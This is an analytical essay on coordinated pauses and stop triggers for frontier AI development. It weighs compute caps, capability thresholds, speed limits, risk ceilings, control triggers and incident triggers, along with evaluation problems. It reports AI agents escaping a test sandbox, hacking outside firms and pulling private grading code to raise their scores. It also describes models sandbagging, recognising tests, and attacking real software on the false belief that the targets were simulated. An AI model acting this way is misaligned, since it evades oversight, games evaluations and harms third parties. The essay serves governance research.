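Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a stronger model would have led to a cure in 2029 and a one-year halt delays it to 2030, people whom the cure could have saved will die in between.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, reply that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole. Companies could move staff and computing power to applying AI in other fields, and to the safety work that would let development speed up again. Existing models have a lot of unused capability. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve, and reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, even argues that pacing is the faster route, because slower development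 goes more smoothly.

These replies are convincing for a pause of several months, but less so the longer a halt lasts, because existing models will not find every cure, however many people use them. The draft treaty for a halt states that a five-year pause may be too short. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to oppose any drift into "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

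### Who writes the rules, and who decides

Critics noticed that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause the same week it filed confidentially for its stock market listing. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also remarks on the timing. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a commercial explanation too, since a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

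Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but finds that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Embedded evaluators either earn salaries like those of Anthropic's staff, paid by people with a stake in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and fines banks that misbehave.

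This is a good argument against voluntary evaluators, but it is less convincing as a reading of Amodei, whom Karpf accuses of wanting the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to impose embedded evaluators on every frontier company. In November, he also wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws, supports Karpf's suspicion better than the essays do.

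A joint halt does favour the leader in one way, because it freezes the ranking. Under the invented rule, A would keep its nine-task lead over B for as long as the halt lasted. But Sacks's dare does not account for the collective action problem. A company that declines to halt alone may be protecting its profits or may believe that halting alone would achieve nothing, and observers cannot tell which from its refusal.

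Some people object to anyone having the power to stop AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". The AI Daily Brief reports that some critics consider concentrated power the real danger. Fist and Khan answer that unrestrained automation concentrates power too. Companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay would leave the public much further behind, and one company might gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

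The danger also depends on how much discretion the rule allows. An agency that decides whether to approve each model can favour its friends, while a panel that may only compare a test result with a published number has much less room to do so. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

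### Racing up to the line

A published line may become a target. If a halt at 50 percent freezes the ranking, A and B each have a reason to hurry towards that line so that they are ahead when the halt begins. A company at 48 percent could also claim to be safe because it had not crossed the line. The researchers in the interview study were divided on red lines, and one warned that more concrete lines have less to do with the danger they are meant to prevent.

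Without a line, though, A and B would still race, and they would not stop at 50 percent. The line does harm only if it makes them approach it faster than they otherwise would, or if it reassures officials who would have acted sooner. Both could happen. Drafters can reduce the incentive to speed up by setting the line well short of the danger and by limiting the rate of progress before it, which is one reason to combine a stop threshold with pacing. But another of the researchers pointed out that a very early line could block useful work without improving safety.

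### Is self-improvement as dangerous as the companies think?

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the sceptical response to the June proposal. Anthropic had also given reasons for doubt, noting that its models were worse at choosing research problems than at solving them, and that progress might stall for lack of a new idea or enough electricity. Fist and Khan found that the evidence was still mixed in August. Anthropic's measurements suggested that capabilities were improving faster, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up.

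The evidence has since shifted towards the companies' view. Anthropic determined in November that it had met its own threshold, and METR found a speed-up in OpenAI's training. Neither finding shows that progress will become uncontrollable, and a shortage of computing power or data could still hold it back.

A sceptic who is sure that AI will never do half of A's research by itself can still accept a stop threshold of 50 percent, because they should expect the halt never to happen. Fist and Khan hope that concrete thresholds will let people with different forecasts compromise in this way. The sceptic still has to pay for the evaluators, though, and might fear that a faulty test would trigger a halt or that officials would later lower the threshold.

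### Facts and values

Mowshowitz attributes most sincere disagreement about AI policy to different forecasts of how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. This is true of several disputes about a common stopping point. They concern questions of fact that nobody can answer well yet: how quickly AI can improve itself, how much danger a month of safety research removes, and whether one company's halt would encourage others to stop.

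The dispute over delayed benefits is also partly about facts. Suppose a year's halt delays a cure that would save a million lives a year. The world has about eight billion people, so the halt saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Two people who count every life equally can disagree about the halt only if they disagree about how much it lowers that chance. If one of them instead gives more weight to a patient who is dying now than to a small change in everyone's chance of survival, better forecasts may not resolve their disagreement.

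How much risk to accept depends on values. Soares says that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others at over 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about its safety. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40 percent, and still works at Anthropic. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Even if all three agreed on the odds, they might choose to stop at different levels of risk.

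Who should choose the level is also a question of values. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to determine the pace of AI, and thinks they cannot work until the public knows much more about what companies are training and using internally. A and B could agree on a level next month, but the people who would bear most of the risk would have had no say.

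## What should trigger a stop?

A and B have to choose what to measure before they can choose a level. People have proposed six kinds of trigger: training compute, a model's capability, the speed of AI research, an estimate of risk, the state of a company's safeguards, and an accident. Each can fire too early and halt harmless work, or too late, when the dangerous model already exists. It can also fail to fire because the danger comes from something nobody is measuring.

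### Training compute

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would set three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP in a run of post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists.
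- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lowest limit and nearly two years to reach the highest. The treaty would require monitoring of every larger cluster, so a secret run above the highest limit would be very slow.

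The cap would trigger a stop early, as MIRI intends. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The treaty would allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

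A fixed cap gets weaker every year. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continues, in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, will produce a model as capable as a run at the cap does today. A single discovery can also weaken the cap suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals about two years of progress at the estimated rate.

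The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, but the caps would soon be useless without them. The treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, but a change would last beyond 30 days only if the United States and China both agreed to it.

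Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. The treaty does not count this as training because the model's parameters don't change. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap, and then runs tens of thousands of copies on a problem for two months. The copies could use more compute than training did without reaching any of the three limits, although the research ban might apply.

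MIRI concedes that once a model can do a substantial share of AI research, governments would need to control how companies run models as well as how they train them. MIRI wants to stop before such a model exists mainly because this would be more invasive. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so it may be too late to rely on controlling training alone.

Another compute limit caps the share of a company's compute that may go toward making models more capable, including experiments and post-training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In its example, a company uses 64 percent before the cap. But the same percentage allows more compute as the company's total grows. If the total quadrupled in a year, 15 percent of the new total would equal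 60 percent of the old one, and researchers would have almost as much compute as before the cap.

### Autonomous AI research

Among AI capabilities, A and B worry most about the ability to do AI research. In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes this line in one place as what an AI system should be "able" to do and in another as what it should be "allowed" to do. Suppose A's model could design its successor unaided, but a manager always has to sign off. A has crossed the line under the first wording but not the second. The second wording also depends on what counts as approval. A manager who spends five minutes on a plan that took the model a week has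 given explicit approval but very little oversight. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear.

Twenty experts met for two days to make the idea more precise and agreed on two thresholds. A company reaches the first when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering, meaning that it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents for this work than by laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. Suppose a company produces 100 units of research a month. Without agents it would produce 40, and with agents but half the staff it would produce 60. It has crossed the threshold because it would lose 60 units by giving up the agents and only 40 through the layoffs. These losses have to be estimated, since no company will lay off half its staff to measure them.

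The AI Futures Project proposes a later milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its forecasters' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by then, and some would begin it now.

The second threshold from the workshop is much closer to the feared outcome. AI agents cross it if they can rapidly, for example within a year, bring themselves or other systems to capabilities sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do so with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Nobody can safely test whether agents can do this, so evaluators would have to rely on weaker evidence, and a stop that waited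 for proof would come too late.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want developers to have certain safeguards in place by the time each threshold is reached, and they warn that most of these safeguards take more than two years to prepare. A government that halted work at the first threshold would be going further than they propose.

Suggested indicators include how much code AI agents write. That indicator would trigger a stop early. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026 but led only about 26 percent of the company's research in August.

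Even a good capability trigger comes late, because evaluators can fully test a model only after the company has trained it. By the time they report that A's model completes 55 percent of the research tasks, A already has the model and a thief could steal it. A and B can allow for this by setting the trigger below the level they fear. But a model that deliberately does badly on the tests might still score below any trigger they choose.

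### A fivefold speed-up

A trigger based on speed fires when AI research accelerates by a set amount. For example, OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months.

Suppose "several" means six months. At five times the ordinary pace, the company would make 6 × 5 = 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before the trigger fires. A generation of models would take about four weeks, so the company could produce six new generations while it waited for confirmation.

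This calculation favors the rule because it assumes the pace jumps overnight from the ordinary pace to five times that. If the pace had climbed steadily over the previous year, it would have averaged three times the ordinary pace that year, adding 36 months of progress. The company would then have made five and a half years of ordinary progress in a year and a half.

The delay is the speed-up multiplied by the confirmation period, so drafters can shorten it by reducing either. With a twofold speed-up and a three-month confirmation period, the delay equals six months of ordinary progress. But requiring a smaller speed-up or a shorter confirmation period makes false alarms more likely. A large new data centre or one lucky discovery might double a company's pace for three months even if AI did none of the research.

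The result also depends heavily on what counts as progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR calculated a factor of about seven for OpenAI, based on the first stage of training. A fivefold trigger would have fired on METR's figure for OpenAI but not on the figure for Anthropic. The figures describe different companies, but they also measure different things, and A and B would have to agree on one measure.

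Speed triggers can miss a danger that develops at an ordinary pace. A company whose research never accelerates could still build a model that its staff cannot control.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would apply without waiting for confirmation. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would be barred from using it to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend that period. With a 90-day delay, each round of self-improvement would take at least three months, however capable the models were. But a company could get around the limit by releasing a series of small improvements and claiming that none of them was significant.

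Lifland estimates that the limit would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it would apply to every improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Lifland expects this would cause a delay of about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

### One percent a month

Compute, capability and speed are all proxies for what people care about, the chance of a disaster. In August, AI Futures Project proposed regulating that chance directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. An example rule in the proposal would require a company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month.

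The project derived this figure from a scenario in which AI, developed at full speed, would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. In that scenario, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 percent at full speed. Regulation could cut it to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The project then divided that risk among three frontier companies.

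Three companies running for 17 months make 51 company-months. If each carries an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all of them is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 40 percent. The 1 percent is an average. The project expects risk to rise over time, so the maximum for any single month would have to be higher.

This is far more risk than other industries accept. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would destroy an aircraft. At that limit, an aircraft would have to fly non-stop for more than 1,100 years to build up a 1 percent risk. Each AI company would be allowed that much risk every month, and a failure could kill everyone alive, not just the people on one plane. AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high", but thinks companies might struggle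 to meet even this one.

The monthly ceiling also lets total risk grow the longer development takes. If development took 34 months instead of 17, and all three companies ran the maximum allowed risk every month, the total risk would rise to about 64 percent. Slowing down would help only if the monthly risk fell too. A limit on each company's total risk would address this better than a monthly limit.

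A risk ceiling gives companies an incentive to reduce risk. A company could continue development if it switched to a safer but less efficient kind of AI, or withdrew a model it had caught misbehaving. Under a compute cap, neither step would allow it to use more compute.

But the risk estimate would come from people's judgement. Suppose three assessors put A's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. Their average is 1.2 percent, so A must stop, while their median is 0.5 percent, so A may continue. If the third assessor is an alarmist, using the average stops A too early. But using the median lets A continue even if that assessor is the only one who understands the model. A would have an incentive to press for assessors who give low estimates. A hostile government could press for ones who give high estimates, which would be harder to prove than a false count of FLOP.

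Three months later, the same project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, in which Westover (2026) argues against relying on such judgements for now. Westover criticises a rule that lets a company deploy a model only after it has convinced auditors that the model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have no firm basis for refusing. They would be under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, since the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.

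The project had said in August that a risk ceiling would be ideal if done well but would need more preparation than its other proposals, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Westover's objection is persuasive for 2026, when no one can reliably tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk.

### When safeguards fall behind

Under Amodei's November proposal, the government would block a company from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Lifland). Evaluators would therefore have to observe what a model can do and how well the company can contain it, but they would not have to estimate the probability of disaster.

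Suppose A's model completes 33 of the 60 research tasks and B's completes 24. A monitors its model closely and keeps it on secured computers, while B lets its model work unsupervised on machines connected to the internet. A rule based on capability alone would stop A first, even though B may well be more dangerous. A control trigger could stop B and let A continue, and would give both companies a reason to spend money on safeguards.

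Amodei's wording does not specify how much safety has to improve for a given gain in capability. For example, if A's model becomes twice as good at finding software flaws, it is unclear whether A's monitoring should catch twice as many attacks or all of them. Officials could therefore block every model or approve every model, depending on how strict they are. A company could also cite a long list of new safeguards that had never been tested against a model trying to get around them.

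Clymer and colleagues' recommendations could supply a first version of the missing level. They say that by the time AI agents do most of a company's research, its staff should understand in detail how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect an agent that starts an unauthorised training run. A and B could agree that a company past that point must halt unless it meets both requirements. Deciding whether it does would still take judgement, but evaluators could test the second requirement by staging an unauthorised run and seeing whether staff noticed.

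Anthropic is already applying a control trigger to itself, but only for releases. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. The pause keeps customers from misusing the new models, but Anthropic's researchers can still use them after the 14-day wait, so it does little to reduce the danger of AI research running out of control.

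### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside a locked testing environment but escaped onto the open internet. They broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and the cloud computing firm Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, as Axios reports.

METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents built on the others' work to run commands on its own research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved its private grading code. OpenAI disclosed the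 break-in two days later.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei was alarmed because some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

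Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI's written account says the company paused only certain research runs. In both accounts, the accident stopped work quickly, without a forecast or a disputed measurement. But no rule had required OpenAI to stop, and its rivals carried on. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is roughly what a shared incident trigger would require.

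The hard part is deciding which incidents should trigger a stop. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. OpenAI's agents carried out attacks autonomously but caused little loss, so a trigger that required this much harm would not have been met.

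A and B could instead choose a trigger based on conduct, such as an AI system entering an outside computer without permission. This trigger would have caught the July break-in, but it might fire very often. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One solution would be to halt only the model involved after a minor breach, and every frontier company after a major one.

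An incident trigger fires only after something has gone wrong, so it is useful only if people survive the first serious accident. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would not set off the trigger until it was too late. The trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because the company that watches its models most closely will find the most, and each one could halt its work.

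### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford, published their survey in August 2025. They had invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Among the respondents who gave their details, 31 percent lived in the United States. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of this group.

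The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (average 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest could affect how people set thresholds (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the choice to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected.

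Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute, and the average answer was only 0.28. They agreed much more strongly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. People from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Companies would have to pay for the scrutiny, which may explain some of the difference.

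Experts also disagreed about when to pause. The survey's term "capability threshold" covers both what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, so it resembles the control trigger. Average support for using such thresholds to decide whether to pause development was 0.50, with the second-widest spread of responses. Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. It was 1.27 for pausing after a model crossed a red line, which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. This definition probably inflates the 1.27, because anyone who accepts that a capability is unacceptable has almost agreed to stop.

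On average, the experts were neutral (0.00) about strict rules based on risk estimates, such as a ban on deploying any model above a risk threshold. The main reason was that current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. But the experts did want companies to examine a model further if it exceeded such a threshold (1.49).

The results are good evidence that experts distrust any single measure, but weaker evidence of what they would accept now. They answered almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and the four types of threshold the survey defined did not include speed or incidents. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are a good idea.

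### Combining triggers

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and better tests or monitoring could change several of them.

| Trigger | Ease of checking | Closeness to the danger | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High: developers can estimate it before training | Low, and falling as algorithms improve | Fairly high for training, low for compute used afterwards |
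| Capability | Medium: evaluators need a trained model and good tests | Fairly high | Medium: a company or a model can hold back on tests |
| Speed of research | Low: it needs a baseline and months of data | Medium: it shows the pace but not the level reached | Low: companies can dispute what counts as progress |
| Estimated risk | Low: assessors rely on judgement | Highest, if the estimate is right | Low: companies can press for lenient assessors |
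| Control | Medium: evaluators can test some safeguards | High | Medium: safeguards can look better than they are |
| Incident | High if outsiders notice, low if only the company knows | High, but only after the event | Low: companies can hide incidents or avoid looking |

No trigger does well in all three columns. Training compute is the easiest to check but the least closely tied to the danger, while estimated risk is the reverse. This is the main reason several proposals use more than one trigger.

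How drafters combine triggers matters as much as which ones they choose. Suppose two triggers each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and halt 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either trigger is enough for a halt, they miss only 4 percent of dangerous models but halt 19 percent of safe ones. If a halt requires both, they miss 36 percent of dangerous models but halt only 1 percent of safe ones.

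MIRI's draft treaty forbids any training run above its compute cap, whatever the model can do. Its technical body can also pause an approved run below the cap if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Amodei's control trigger blocks a model only if its capability is high and its safeguards have fallen behind. The two proposals differ because MIRI thinks that missing one dangerous model could kill everyone, while Amodei also wants to keep the benefits of continued development.

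A third approach uses an easily checked trigger to decide when to apply one that is harder to check. Evaluators cannot examine every model, but they could examine every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and halt work on those that reach the capability level. Many respondents to a public consultation held alongside the survey wanted compute to complement other thresholds in this way. But evaluators would never see a dangerous model trained with less compute, so the compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

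AI Futures Project would combine triggers over time. It suggests starting with limits on how companies use their compute, which auditors could enforce soon, and adjusting them as measurements of capability improve. It would add risk estimates last, once there were trusted assessors.

Mistakes in different triggers are rarely independent. If a model hides its abilities from evaluators, risk assessors would also underestimate it, and weak safeguards could look adequate. Triggers based on capabilities, risk and safeguards might then all fail together, and adding another of the same kind would hardly help. Adding a compute threshold helps because it fails for different reasons. A deceptive model cannot change how many operations its developer has already used to train it.

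## Can anyone tell reliably that the threshold has been crossed?

Suppose A and B agree that both will halt once either company's best model completes 30 of the 60 research tasks. Evaluators have two weeks to test each new model and report how many tasks it completes.

### From a list of tasks to a verdict

The evaluators start by choosing tasks. Making a program run twice as fast is easy to grade but covers little of what a researcher does. Deciding which experiment to run next is central to research and very hard to grade. The evaluators also have to keep the tasks secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is.

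A short list of tasks gives an imprecise estimate. A's model completes 33 of the 60 tasks, or 55 percent. If those tasks are a random sample of AI research, the usual margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the model's true share could be from 42 to 68 percent. With the same score on 600 tasks, the range would be 51 to 59 percent, and the evaluators could be fairly confident that the model was over the threshold.

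Evaluators then have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because nobody gave it the right tools, clear instructions or enough time. If a model solves a task on 40 percent of its attempts, and evaluators allow five independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. A would prefer the evaluators to allow one attempt. A fairer rule would give the model at least as much computing power as A's own researchers would use on the same task.

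Test conditions can determine whether progress seems to speed up. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around when reasoning models arrived, and one of its four measures showed none. In that test, models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

A and B must also choose what success rate to require. The usual measure of task length requires success only half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR puts at 4 hours and 50 minutes by this measure. If A and B required success four times out of five, the same model would get a much shorter time and might fall below the threshold.

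Finally, the evaluators need a safety margin. Suppose A and B fear a model that can do 50 percent of the tasks, tests may understate ability by 8 points, and models gain about 3 points a month. If two months pass between tests, the trigger should be 50 − 8 − 6 = 36 percent, or 22 tasks. B's model, which completes 24, would then trigger a halt as well. The 8-point estimate is the weak part of this calculation. Anthropic dropped the buffer in its own policy because nobody knew how to calculate it reliably.

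### When the tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. After that, it can show that a model can do the hardest tasks, but not how much more the model can do. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted that an Anthropic system card (the report a company publishes with a model) described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation. METR reached a similar view in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

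A stop threshold can still work if models eventually saturate the test, meaning they score at or near the maximum. If the threshold is 30 of 60 tasks, the test only has to be accurate around 30. Saturation is a problem when evaluators use an easy test to rule out danger. A low score is reassuring, but a perfect score does not show that the model is dangerous, so the evaluators then need other evidence.

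Companies have filled this gap partly by asking their staff. METR found that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was too small, that its questions were poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion, but largely because of evidence that emerged later. Staff estimates also vary widely. METR gave little weight to informal polls at Anthropic in October, which included guesses that AI had sped up work twelvefold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

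A better test would be an experiment in which programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. But many programmers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to understate AI's effect.

### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also caught many cases of cheating. This method depends on the model writing down what it is doing.

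AI Futures Project suggests two further checks. Evaluators could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. They could also have AI auditors search a company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly. The project thinks these checks would probably catch sandbagging. But the extra training might teach the model something new, and a company would then argue that the evaluators had created the capability they reported.

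Many models now suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as one of several signs that oversight is weakening. However, a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it, and a careful model might reasonably consider it in most artificial situations.

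Anthropic's audits give some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator used tools for reading a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

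A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, or behave badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

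As a result, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence for a model's safety than it used to be, though bad behaviour still counts against the model. A control threshold needs both kinds of evidence, because it lets a company continue if the company can show that its model is safe to use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves one time in ten. If it never suspected a test, 100 trials would almost certainly expose it. If it suspects a test in 96 of the 100, only four trials can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Evaluators would then need 25 times as many trials to learn as much. Even that estimate assumes the model reveals its suspicions whenever it has them.

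A and B could partly avoid the problem by testing the safeguards instead of the model's intentions, for instance with a staged escape or training run. This works even if the model knows it is being tested, provided that it tries its hardest, so evaluators still face the problem of elicitation.

### Did Anthropic's pace double?

METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed of AI research at a single company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unreleased models' test scores, training compute data and staffing data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

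The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to scores before October 2025 and another to scores since then. The second line was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

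The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. It fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that somebody looking only at public models could see a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise no change in pace. An evaluator without access to unreleased models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

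A jump and a faster pace can look alike when there are few data points. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay fitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If A and B had agreed to stop at twice the old pace, Anthropic would be almost exactly at the threshold by METR's line and well below it by dprkay's.

Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not be the whole cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace 1.8-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes training models to reason at length as another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a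 year later. This explanation fits the public scores about as well as the idea that AI agents caused the acceleration. However, METR saw much more than the public scores, including data on how each stage of training had improved.

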